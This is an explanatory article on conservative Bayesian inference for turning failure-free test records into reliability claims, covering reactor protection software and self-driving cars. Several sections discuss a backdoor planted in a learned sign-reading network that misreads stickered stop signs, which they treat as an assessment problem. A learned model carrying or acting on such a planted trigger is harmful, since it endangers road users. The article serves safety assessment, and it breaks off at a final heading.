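# Conservative Bayesian reliability claims when a planted fault cannot be excluded

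## How failure-free testing becomes a reliability claim

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a statistical method for turning a record of failure-free operation into a claim about how reliable a system is. Before testing, an assessor states a few beliefs about the system. The method then uses the complete set of beliefs that fits those few and gives the most pessimistic result. Researchers developed CBI for systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and later extended it to autonomous vehicles. It is harder to apply when someone may have planted a fault that causes no failures until a chosen trigger appears. CBI builds on an older, simpler calculation that needs only a count of successes.

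### The terms, with an automated car as the example

Developers test a self-driving function by letting it drive a car on public roads, usually with a trained operator behind the wheel, and counting the miles.

A failure is an event, such as a car not braking for a pedestrian. A fault is the defect that makes the failure possible, and a system can contain one for years without failing. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software does not wear out, so its faults are present from the start. A program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Failure is still a matter of chance, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will trigger it or when they will arrive.

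A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly. For a reactor's protection system it is a set of sensor readings that calls for a shutdown; for the car it is one mile driven. The probability of failure on demand (pfd), written q, is the unknown chance that the system fails on a demand. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give a definition that one can write as a sum. Let w(d) be the relative frequency with which the input d turns up in use. Then

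q = the sum of w(d) over all inputs d on which the program's output is wrong.

The frequencies w(d) make up the operational profile, so q depends on both the program and the profile. The same driving software has one q in a dry, sunny city and another on mountain roads in winter. A test gives evidence about q only if its test cases occur with the same frequencies as in real use. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) use the term "statistical testing" only for tests of this kind.

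Part of the driving function is a learned component, meaning software (usually a neural network) whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. One example is the network that finds pedestrians in the camera image. According to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance. Assessors therefore have to rely more on the record of operation. A backdoor in a learned component is deliberately planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular sticker on a road sign. Test miles without the trigger look the same whether or not the backdoor exists, so it is unclear how strong a reliability claim a failure-free record can support once an assessor takes that possibility seriously.

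### The zero-failure calculation

Suppose the system fails on each demand with the same probability q, independently of the other demands. The probability that it completes n demands without failure is then (1 − q)^n.

Now let the target be a pfd below 1 in 1,000. A system that just misses the target, with q = 0.001, survives n demands with probability 0.999^n, and a worse system has a smaller chance still. The tester picks n large enough to make that probability at most 1%:

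0.999^n ≤ 0.01, hence n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9.

After 4,603 demands without a failure, the tester may therefore claim a pfd below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. The figure in the literature is often 4,602, because a Bayesian version of the calculation needs one demand fewer. When p is small, claiming a pfd below p requires about 4.6/p failure-free demands at 99% confidence and about 3/p at 95%.

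Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a reactor protection system with a required probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000, for which the utility agreed to show no failures in 5,000 simulated demands. The requirement was modest because the plant had other lines of defence. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), the original requirement for the software at the British reactor Sizewell B was ten times stricter, at 1 in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Demonstrating the stricter figure at 99% confidence would have taken about 46,000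 failure-free demands.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the same formula to cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that an automated fleet does no worse, with a death as the failure and a mile as the demand, one needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

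without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. This is the minimum, since it presupposes a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, if it were in fact equal to the human one, the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

The formula holds only if testers notice every failure, q stays constant, and future inputs have the same distribution as the test inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be identical, not just similar, and give an example. A special combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it no longer does its critical job. The supplier's operating history will usually not contain that combination. If it occurs occasionally in a customer's plant, the software will fail occasionally, even though the customer's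 inputs otherwise match the historical ones. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe assessors who switched on a GPS jammer near software that, its developer had assured them, did not depend on GPS. The software soon stopped working as intended.

A constant failure rate is hard to assume for the car because developers keep changing its software. Zhao and colleagues apply the constant-rate model to a finalised version in fixed conditions. They argue that the model can also serve as a first approximation for a car under development if a separate, unchanging safety monitor keeps the overall failure rate low.

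A clean record can also mislead if it follows a failed one. Littlewood and Wright show that after engineers fix a fault found in testing, it is not always cautious to ignore the earlier successes and require the full 4,603 failure-free demands again. The early failure is evidence against the product, and even an unrepaired system would eventually pass if it could take the test often enough. In their Bayesian treatment, a failure on the 1,000th demand raises the number of failure-free demands still required from 4,602 to 5,635.

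### Two meanings of confidence

Classical confidence and Bayesian confidence have, in the words of Zhao and colleagues, "radically different meanings", although the numbers often look alike.

In the classical reading, q is a fixed but unknown number and is not assigned a probability. The 99% describes the test, which a system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass at most 1% of the time. Kalra and Paddock follow this reading and speak of a confidence level rather than a probability because, once the data are collected, the interval either contains the true failure rate or does not.

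A Bayesian assessor describes uncertainty about q with a probability distribution. The distribution held before the test is the prior. To get the posterior, the assessor applies Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior by the probability of the observed record, here (1 − q)^n, and rescaling the result so that it adds up to one. Bayesian confidence in a bound is the posterior probability that q lies below it.

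With a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over all values of q from 0 to 1, the two readings nearly agree. After n clean demands, the posterior probability that q is below p is 1 − (1 − p)^(n+1). The exponent is n + 1 rather than the n of the classical formula, which is why the figure is 4,602. Bishop and colleagues use that figure, so they state the result as a probability of 0.01 that the pfd is greater than 1 in 1,000.

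With other priors, the assessor's posterior probability and the classical confidence differ. In an invented case, the pfd is either 1 in 1,000, which misses the target, or 1 in 10,000, which meets it. Passing 4,603 demands without failure gives 99% classical confidence. A system that misses the target passes this test with probability 0.01, and one that meets it passes with probability 0.63. An assessor who began with even odds is 98% sure after the test that the system meets the target. Another assessor, who knew of a shoddy development process and gave the system only a 1% chance of meeting the target beforehand, is 39% sure.

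Neither kind of confidence answers what an operator most wants to know, which is whether the system will get through its working life. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating the pfd as if it were 1 in 1,000 once the test is over, because the remaining 1% of belief covers everything from 1 in 1,000 up to certain failure. Their Bayesian formula for prediction shows how much this matters. With the uniform prior, the probability that the next m demands all succeed after n clean ones is

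(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 4,602 demands without a failure, the chance that the next 4,602 will also be failure-free is one half. An operator who wants to be 99% sure of no failure can claim that for only the next 46 demands. By the same calculation, a car that has driven 275 million miles without a death has an even chance of driving another 275 million without one.

### Where testing alone runs out

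Two 1993 articles established that no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate the most demanding reliability targets. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, studied life-critical software such as flight control, which may be required to have a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At that rate the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a single copy on test would take over 1.1 million years, on average, to fail for the first time, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion for what they called ultra-high reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the committee behind IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends probabilistic testing but accepts that it can hardly demonstrate such levels.

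The time needed for testing depends on how often demands arise as well as on the target. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test for the same one-in-a-billion requirement shrinks to 16 days. Reactor protection is closer to this case because real demands are rare and a simulator can produce thousands. A flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, so testers can do little to test it faster than real time.

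Butler and Finelli also ruled out two ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers remove bugs. For a program with published data, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the fitted curve reached the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The other was to run several separately written versions and combine their outputs by voting, on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson had tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. When the true rate of joint failures is very low, no practical experiment can measure it.

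Road vehicles fall between the reactor and the aircraft. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles by 2015, and its successor, Waymo, had passed 20 million by 2020. A large enough fleet can reach the RAND figure of 275 million miles, but driving that far without a death would only show parity with human drivers. Zhao and colleagues expect developers to aim for roughly one fatal event in ten billion miles. Supporting that claim at 95% confidence takes about 30 billion miles without a death, all on software with no significant changes.

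The RAND calculation also assumes that nothing is known about the car beforehand, which is hardly ever true. In a December 2025 discussion on the System Safety mailing list, titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one contributor objected that "nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions", and that the realistic problem is how much the driving adds to the confidence these already justify. That confidence may come from a simple monitor that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means, or from good results in simulation. Such evidence enters a Bayesian calculation through the prior, and a favourable prior can greatly reduce the number of miles needed.

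It can also do harm, because a clean record contains too little information to correct a bad prior. Assessors commonly pick a beta distribution for mathematical convenience, with the density of q proportional to q^(a−1)(1 − q)^(b−1). After a long run of n clean demands, the probability that the next n will also be clean is then roughly 1/2^a, which is 25% for a = 2, 50% for a = 1 and 93% for a = 0.1. Few assessors could justify choosing one value of a over another, yet that choice determines the result. They can more easily defend a partial statement, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below some figure, which is all that CBI requires.

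## What it means to believe that software is fault-free

An assessor may bring to CBI a belief, held with probability P, that the software has no faults of the kind that matters. If the belief is true, the software will never fail.

### Requirements and environment

In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) call a program correct if it executes correctly on every possible demand, and faulty otherwise. In the notation used for the pfd, let D be the set of demands the environment can produce, and F the set of demands on which the program's output is wrong. The program is fault-free if no demand belongs to both sets. Every term in the sum that defines q is then zero, so q is zero.

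Whether software counts as fault-free depends on the requirements it is judged against. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) count only faults that would make the software violate a safety requirement. A driving function that brakes too sharply for comfort could be fault-free in this sense. A subcontractor might instead count faults against the written specification in its contract, even if that specification is wrong. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) calls software correct if it meets its stated requirements, and perfect only if those requirements are also the right ones.

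D depends on the environment. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment. The definition does not include the demand frequencies w(d), so they do not affect whether software is perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a claim of fault-freeness therefore carries over to any new use with the same range of demands and required responses. A pfd does not, because it depends on the frequencies.

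Any given program either has relevant faults or has none, so P is most naturally read as a degree of belief. P can also be read as a frequency, an interpretation that *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) takes from earlier work. P is then the chance that a program is fault-free when drawn from all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the same task. Evidence about P in this sense comes from many programs, not from many demands on one program as it does for q.

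### What the belief is worth over a long life

The probability that a program gets through m demands without failure is

P + (1 − P) × (probability that a faulty program survives m demands).

The second term cannot be negative, so P is a lower bound on reliability over any horizon. As m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, while the first term, P, stays constant.

Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it never fails, one must show a pfd of at most 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 460,000 demands without a failure, by the zero-failure formula. A 90% probability that the system is fault-free gives the same assurance.

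The advantage grows with the number of demands. Bertolino and Strigini calculate the chance that three products get through their whole service lives without a failure, for different values of q:

| Product and service life | Demands | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in 10 million | q = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system, 30 years | 60 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Flight-critical system, 400 airliners, 30 years | 3.6 million | about 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
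| Critical system in a million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 5% |

Testers can demonstrate a probability of failure on demand that is low enough for the reactor, but even if the car's software fails on average only once in a billion trips, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure somewhere in the fleet.

Aviation rules already require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody anticipates one during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. Rushby explains how this becomes the familiar figure of one in a billion per flight hour. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours, and if a design has a hundred potential catastrophic failures, each can have a probability of only about one in a billion per hour. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that 90% confidence that a piece of avionics has no fault capable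 of causing a catastrophe would satisfy the lifetime requirement by itself, but they doubt that it would satisfy the public. If the software were faulty, it might fail on 1% of flights, so regulators would also want some evidence about that case, which could be far more modest than a demonstration of one in a billion.

Two space projects show how likely software can be to fail when it does contain a fault. The Space Shuttle's software, as first delivered, had a bug that caused a synchronisation error on more than one start in a hundred. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. Bertolino and Strigini conclude that realistic testing remains useful even to someone with strong grounds for believing the software is fault-free, since a single test can expose a fault like Ariane 5's.

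A single relevant failure reduces P to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a merit, because engineers do withdraw a supposedly fault-free product after such a failure and look for the fault. If no failures are observed, a conservative reliability claim falls towards P as the horizon grows. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds a similar limit when the assessor states P and also divides the remaining belief among several ranges of the pfd. Over long horizons, the worst-case reliability then falls towards the smallest posterior probability of fault-freeness consistent with those beliefs.

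### Very small failure probabilities and engineering goals

Testing can hardly distinguish a pfd of zero from a tiny one. The 2015 paper by Zhao and colleagues considers an assessor who is 90% sure the software is fault-free, gives 9% probability to a pfd above zero but below 1 in 1,000, and gives the last 1% to anything worse. In the worst case that fits these beliefs, 100,000 demands without a failure raise the 90% only to 90.9%, and further testing adds practically nothing. The tests eliminate the 1% but not the 9%, which in this case lies on pfds so close to zero that no realistic test would produce a failure.

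For many purposes this does not matter. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) calls a component "quasi-perfect" if it is close enough to perfect in practice. Similarly, near-fault-freeness means a pfd too small to matter over the period of interest. How small it must be depends on the number of demands in that period. If q is one in a billion, a system that faces 10,000 demands has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever failing and could pass as near-fault-free. The car system in the table has the same q but faces too many demands to qualify.

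Assessors usually make a weaker claim for self-driving cars. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that driving software performs a complex task with imperfect machine learning, so nobody can expect it to be fault-free. Instead of P, the assessor states a confidence θ that the probability of failure per mile is at most an engineering goal ε, and adds a floor below which the failure rate cannot lie. In the paper's example, ε is one in ten billion, a hundred times better than human drivers, and the floor is 10^−15. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a prior of the same form.

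This belief is easier to defend than a belief in fault-freeness, but it supports a weaker guarantee. The corresponding lower bound on the probability of surviving m miles is θ(1 − ε)^m, which falls as m grows. With θ = 90% and the goal just mentioned, the bound is still 90% after a million miles but 33% after ten billion. A 90% probability of fault-freeness would give a bound of 90% in both cases.

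### Simplicity, process and proof

Bertolino and Strigini consider a P above 90% plausible for some programs, such as a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a threshold, output a single bit, and have been checked at length. A high P may also be plausible for a narrow claim about a larger program, such as that its parts can never get stuck waiting for each other, if a formal proof excludes that behaviour. They think the chance of perfection is negligible for word processors and large telephone switches. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, likewise reserve claims about perfection for a backup channel that is extremely simple and extensively analysed.

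Standards for critical software mostly prescribe methods of development and checking. Rushby finds it hard to see how these methods could support a claim about a failure rate. DO-178B, the guidelines for airborne software, sets 57 assurance objectives for software whose failure would be "major" and 65 where it would be "hazardous". Rushby asks how the eight extra objectives could reduce the probability of failure from about 10^−5 to 10^−7. It is easier to believe that they raise the chance of the software having no faults at all. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed testing this theory of certification by experiment.

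Formal verification offers the most direct support for believing that software is fault-free. Engineers describe the software and its required properties in a formal language, and a tool constructs or checks a proof that the software has those properties. Rushby thinks the greatest danger is that the formal statements do not mean what the engineers intended. He notes that mechanical checks of a number of specifications in the language Z found flaws in most of them. He ranks incompleteness second, such as a gap between the verified model and the code that runs. Unsoundness in the proving tool is a distant third. All the major tools have had flaws, but he knows of no false theorem that reached wider use.

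He believes that, with enough care, an assessor could put the probability of a fault at about 1 in 10,000 for wrong formalisation, the same for incompleteness, and 1 in 100,000 or less for the tool. Together these would allow a P of roughly 99.98%. The ranking comes from his personal experience, and the figures are his judgement rather than counts of past failures. He leaves out wrong requirements, which he calls the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems, because an error there would undermine the safety case for the whole system. But his definition of perfection includes having the right requirements, so an assessor who wants P for the finished product has to add this risk.

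### The record of earlier products

Manufacturers often argue that a new system deserves trust because similar systems they built before never failed. Zhao and colleagues turned this argument into a calculation in their 2018 paper. They treat the share of fault-free products from a development process as unknown, and use the records of earlier products to update beliefs about it.

In the simplest illustration, every faulty product has a pfd of 1 in 1,000. The assessor starts with a 5% doubt that the process makes at least 90% of its products fault-free, and a 10% doubt that it makes at least 99% of them fault-free. After ten earlier products each handle 10,000 demands without failure, the 5% doubt falls to 2.1%. With fifty such products, it falls to 0.05%. If the original ten each handle a million demands without failure instead, it stays at 2.1%, because 10,000 failure-free demands had already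 almost ruled out a fault with that pfd. More products therefore help much more than longer records. This changes if faults are harder to trigger. If faulty products have a pfd of one in a million, ten records of 10,000 demands barely reduce the doubt.

Zhao and colleagues also drop the assumption about how often faulty products fail. If the assessor states very few prior beliefs, ten clean records can then even raise the doubt, from 5% to 5.7%. Under the worst prior that fits those beliefs, the good record comes from a process that makes very reliable products but slightly too few perfect ones. Stating a few more prior beliefs can remove the effect.

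Few companies have fifty comparable products. The earlier products must also have been developed in a similar way, ideally by the same team using the same methods under similar budgets and deadlines. If the assessor widens the group to reach a larger number, its members are more likely to differ systematically.

A more basic objection is that nobody ever knew the earlier products to be fault-free. They had passed many checks and run for a long time without failing, but products that fail very rarely could have the same record. Strigini and Povyakalo accept this. After strict scrutiny and long operation without failure, most of the belief about an earlier product's pfd lies at or near zero. They prove that an assessor making a worst-case prediction of reliability may replace that spread of belief with a single small value. The assessor then states a probability that the new product is equally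 good, and assumes the worst about the remaining cases.

The reply amounts to replacing fault-freeness with near-fault-freeness, which works if the small pfd is small enough for the number of demands ahead. In the earlier example of a system with 10,000 demands ahead of it, an equally good product would need a pfd of at most one in ten million to keep the risk of failure below 1 in 1,000. Showing from operation alone that an earlier product achieved this takes about 30 million failure-free demands at 95% confidence. Reactor protection systems do not have such records, though products in mass use may.

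### A learned component

Very little of this support is available for the network that finds pedestrians in a camera image. The network is far too complex to check line by line. A proof would need a formal statement of which images contain a pedestrian, and developers turned to machine learning because nobody could write such a statement. The danger that Rushby ranks highest is therefore greatest here. Earlier versions of the network do come from a common process, but their developers will usually know of images that each version got wrong. This record is evidence against fault-freeness, and P is close to zero for the full task.

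Narrower claims are easier to support. Engineers might prove that a simple monitor never lets the car exceed a set speed, whatever the network's output. An assessor might also hold a substantial P that the network is free of one class of failures, such as those caused by deliberately planted behaviour. That belief would need a different basis, because a run of earlier networks without planted behaviour is little evidence that no one tampered with this one.

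### A backdoor that normal traffic never triggers

Suppose the narrow claim is about stop signs. A network reads every stop sign correctly unless the sign has a particular sticker on it, which makes the network read it as a speed limit. No road has a sign with this sticker until an attacker prints one.

The same network can be fault-free or faulty, depending on how the assessor defines the environment. If the environment is ordinary traffic without attackers, the set D contains no sign with the sticker. No demand then belongs to both D and F, so the network is fault-free and q is zero. If the environment includes people who might put up the sticker, D contains the marked sign and the network is faulty, even if nobody ever puts one up.

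The published definitions do not settle whether the network is faulty. Bertolino and Strigini write of "every possible demand", which suggests that it is, because the sticker is physically possible. The 2015 paper refers to a specific operating environment, which leaves the decision to the assessor. Strigini and Povyakalo remark that security-critical software could have a similar definition of its own, but they do not develop one.

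Every reliability claim may depend on the environment, but a planted fault differs from the maintenance mode that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, which a customer's plant activates and the supplier's other sites never did. Engineers can study the plant and find out whether that combination occurs, whereas the sticker's appearance depends on what someone decides to do after the assessment.

The backdoor also illustrates the difference between fault-freeness and near-fault-freeness. Suppose that dirt or graffiti happens to resemble the sticker once in a trillion miles. Without attackers, the network is near-fault-free for almost any purpose. Then someone puts the sticker on a sign at a junction that 10,000 cars with this software pass each day, and the network misreads the sign 10,000 times a day. Replacing zero with a very small pfd, as Strigini and Povyakalo do for earlier products, is safe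 only while the frequencies of the demands stay the same. A fault-free network would still be fault-free after the change, provided that D had included the marked sign from the start.

An assessor can hardly exclude attackers on public roads, because anyone can reach a road sign. Excluding them is easier to defend for a protection system inside a guarded plant, but the reliability claim then depends on the guards and locks. Rushby mentions that penetration testers deliberately target the assumptions behind a formal proof, which they regard as the most attractive points of attack. The absence of attackers would be one of those assumptions.

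## Conservative Bayesian inference and its worst-case prior

To update on the test record with Bayes' theorem, an assessor needs both a probability P that the system is fault-free and a distribution for the remaining probability, 1 − P. That distribution covers the case where the system contains a fault, in which its pfd could be any value above zero. CBI lets the assessor leave the distribution unspecified, and takes the lowest reliability that any choice of it would give after the test.

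### Why assessors state only part of a prior

A full prior gives a probability to every range of pfds. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can do this accurately for critical software. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software works on comparatively few products. Hardly any have a pfd near 1, and the reliable ones fail too rarely to show what their pfd is. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts struggle to state even one or two points of the distribution, such as how confident they are that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. A standard curve such as the beta distribution would supply the rest, but when no failures have been observed, the choice of curve can determine the result.

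Bishop and colleagues begin with an assessor who states one belief and has no test results. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 100,000 and wants to know the chance that the next demand fails. That chance is the average of q over the prior. To make it as large as possible, put the 99% at its upper limit of 1 in 100,000 and the other 1% at q = 1:

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

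So 99% confidence that the pfd is no worse than 1 in 100,000 supports a claim of only about 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues recall a more generous argument from the licensing of Sizewell B, that reasonable confidence in a pfd of 1 in 10,000 would justify treating 1 in 1,000 as the true pfd. In the worst case, this argument holds only if the assessor is at least 99.91% confident that the pfd is no worse than 1 in 10,000.

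Nearly all of the 1 in 100 comes from the possibility that the system always fails. A single success would rule that out, so even a little testing changes the worst case a great deal.

### The worst case when the system may be fault-free

Suppose the assessor states only P, observes n demands without a failure, and wants to know the probability that the next m demands will also succeed. Strigini and Povyakalo solved this problem in three steps.

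The first step is to write down the answer for an arbitrary prior. Let A be the average chance that a faulty system survives the n test demands, and B the average chance that it survives all n + m. Both averages run over the assessor's unstated beliefs about q. Bayes' theorem gives

reliability = [P + (1 − P)B] / [P + (1 − P)A].

The second step shows that the worst prior puts all of the remaining probability, 1 − P, on a single pfd. For any spread of belief, there is a single value of q with the same chance A of passing the test. Replacing the spread with that value leaves the denominator unchanged and can only lower the numerator. Suppose half of the belief about faulty systems is on a pfd that gives a 90% chance of passing the test and half is on one that gives a 10% chance, so the average is 50%. If the future period is as long as the test, the chances of surviving both periods are 81%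 and 1%, which average 41%. A single pfd with a 50% chance of passing would give only a 25% chance of surviving both. The spread gives a more favourable forecast because the faulty systems that pass the test are mostly those with lower pfds.

This leaves a prior with two points, P at zero and 1 − P at some q, and the reliability becomes

R(q) = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

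The third step is to find the q that makes R smallest. If q is 1, a faulty system would have failed the first test demand, so a clean record proves that the system is fault-free and R is 1. If q is practically zero, a faulty system will not fail in the future either, and R is again 1. If q is between these extremes, a faulty system could well have passed the test and could well fail afterwards. When the future period is about as long as the test, the q that makes R smallest is therefore of the order of 1/n.

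The case m = n has a simple solution. Write s for (1 − q)^n, the chance that a faulty system passes the test. Then

R = [P + (1 − P)s²] / [P + (1 − P)s].

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − P)s² + 2Ps − P = 0. The positive solution is s = √P/(1 + √P), and the reliability at that point is 2s:

minimum R = 2√P / (1 + √P).

This is 0.83 for P = 0.5 and 0.97 for P = 0.9. The most damaging pfd is about 0.88/n and 0.72/n respectively, or roughly 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 14,000 after 10,000 clean demands.

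Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety-critical system in a car model. If the assessor gives it a 50% chance of being fault-free and the fleet then drives for a year without a relevant failure, the chance of another such year is at least 83%, provided the fleet stays the same size. Before that year of driving, the guaranteed figure was 50%. Neither figure depends on an assumption about how unreliable a faulty system might be.

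Like the zero-failure formula, this one assumes independent demands and a constant q, and a planted fault can break the second assumption.

The guarantee weakens as the claim reaches further into the future. Solving the same equation for other values of m gives these worst-case reliabilities:

| Future demands | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the test (m = n/10) | 97.4% | 99.6% |
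| As many as the test (m = n) | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| Ten times the test (m = 10n) | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| A hundred times the test (m = 100n) | 51.6% | 90.5% |

As m grows, the bound falls back towards P, because the worst-case prior shifts the remaining probability, 1 − P, to pfds far below 1/n, which the test was unlikely to reveal.

Claims about the near future gain much more. After n clean demands, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about 0.28/n if P is 0.5 and 0.039/n if P is 0.9. Reaching 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 280 clean demands if P is 0.5 and about 40 if P is 0.9. An assessor with a uniform prior and no belief in fault-freeness would need 998.

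Nobody could sincerely hold the worst-case prior before the test, because its second point depends on n and m. It is used only to find the lower limit on reliability. Every prior that fits the stated belief, updated in the ordinary way, gives a reliability at least as high as that limit.

### Adding more beliefs

An assessor can often say more than P. Kizito Salako and Rabiu Muhammad worked out the general case in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Their assessor divides the possible pfds into intervals and gives a probability for each. After a failure-free record, the worst prior again places each interval's probability at a single point. One pfd, q*, does the most damage, and the prior gathers as close to it as the stated beliefs allow. Intervals below q* have their probability at their upper ends, intervals above it have theirs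 at their lower ends, and the interval that contains q* has its probability exactly there. The worst-case reliability is

(1 − q*)^m × (n + m)/n.

For m = n this is the 2s of the simpler case.

CBI becomes less pessimistic as the intervals get finer, and its result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference with a complete prior as their widths shrink towards zero. Salako and Muhammad measured the effect of coarse intervals by taking the uniform prior and keeping only three of its probabilities: those of a pfd below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. An assessor with the full uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed, while one who knows only the three probabilities needs 46,861. Both assign the same probabilities to the three intervals, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from how probability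 is distributed within them.

The paper also shows that if one of the stated beliefs is a probability P that the system is fault-free, the worst-case reliability over a fixed number of future demands rises towards 1 as the clean record grows. This holds even when P is small, though the record must then become much longer than the period the claim covers.

### Sixty-nine million miles

For a car, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate per mile is at most an engineering goal ε. The claim is that the rate is at most some larger value p, which is less ambitious than the goal. The worst prior is different here because the measure is the posterior probability that the claim is true.

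Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, found it by asking where each part of the belief would do the claim least good. The probability θ goes to ε itself, because among the rates up to ε a clean record favours that one least. No probability goes between ε and p, where it would support the claim. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record counts against it as little as possible. After n miles without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

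θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Setting this equal to a required confidence c and solving for n gives

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p)].

In their example, p is the American death rate of 1.09 × 10^−8 per mile and ε is a hundredth of that. With θ = 0.9 and c = 0.95, the numerator is ln(19/9), or about 0.75, and the denominator is about 1.08 × 10^−8. The result is 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million that RAND calculated.

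Most of the final confidence comes from the prior. An assessor who starts out 90% confident (θ = 0.9) gives odds of 9 to 1, and the 95% target means odds of 19 to 1, so the 69 million miles only have to roughly double the odds. With θ = 0.5 the requirement is 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's. With θ = 0.1 it is 476 million, and with θ = 0.95 it is zero.

The argument therefore depends on the strength of the grounds for the 90% confidence. Driving could not provide those grounds, because demonstrating the goal directly would take about 27 billion miles. If the confidence rests on a simple monitor that can stop the car, Zhao and colleagues (2020) suggest taking a first value for θ from the proportion of similar monitors, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults after long use. As with P, comparable products are scarce.

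Confidence rises slowly with miles driven. Waymo had driven 20 million miles by 2020. If a finished version of the software had covered that distance without a death, confidence would have risen from 90% to 91.8%. Miles with a safety driver may be weaker evidence, because the driver may prevent deaths that the software would have caused.

The assessor cannot claim a rate below ε, however many miles the fleet drives, because the stated belief allows all of the probability θ to be at exactly ε, where any lower claim would be false. Claims only slightly weaker than the goal are possible but take many miles. With θ = 0.9, CBI requires more miles than the RAND method when the claimed rate p is less than about a third above ε.

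The required mileage becomes practical for less critical vehicles, such as farm machines on closed land. If the goal is 1 failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is 1 in 1,000, then with θ = 0.9 the claim needs about 830 failure-free miles at 95% confidence, compared with roughly 3,000 without the prior.

### A new version or a new city

Zhao and colleagues treat a software update and a move to a new city in the same way. In both cases, they add a probability φ that the car is no worse after the change than before.

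If φ is 1, the old version's miles count in full, so if it drove 69 million, the new version needs no more. If φ is 0.99, the new version must drive another 19 million miles without a death before the assessor can make the same claim about it. If φ is 0.8, it must drive about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal but has only the comparison with the old version to go on for the new one.

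With φ = 0.8, the miles required of the new version first fall as the old version's clean record grows, and then rise without limit. They rise because the stated beliefs allow a 20% chance that the old version is nearly perfect while the new one just misses the target. An extremely long clean record is most likely if the old version is nearly perfect, so such a record raises the probability of this case.

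### What one failure does

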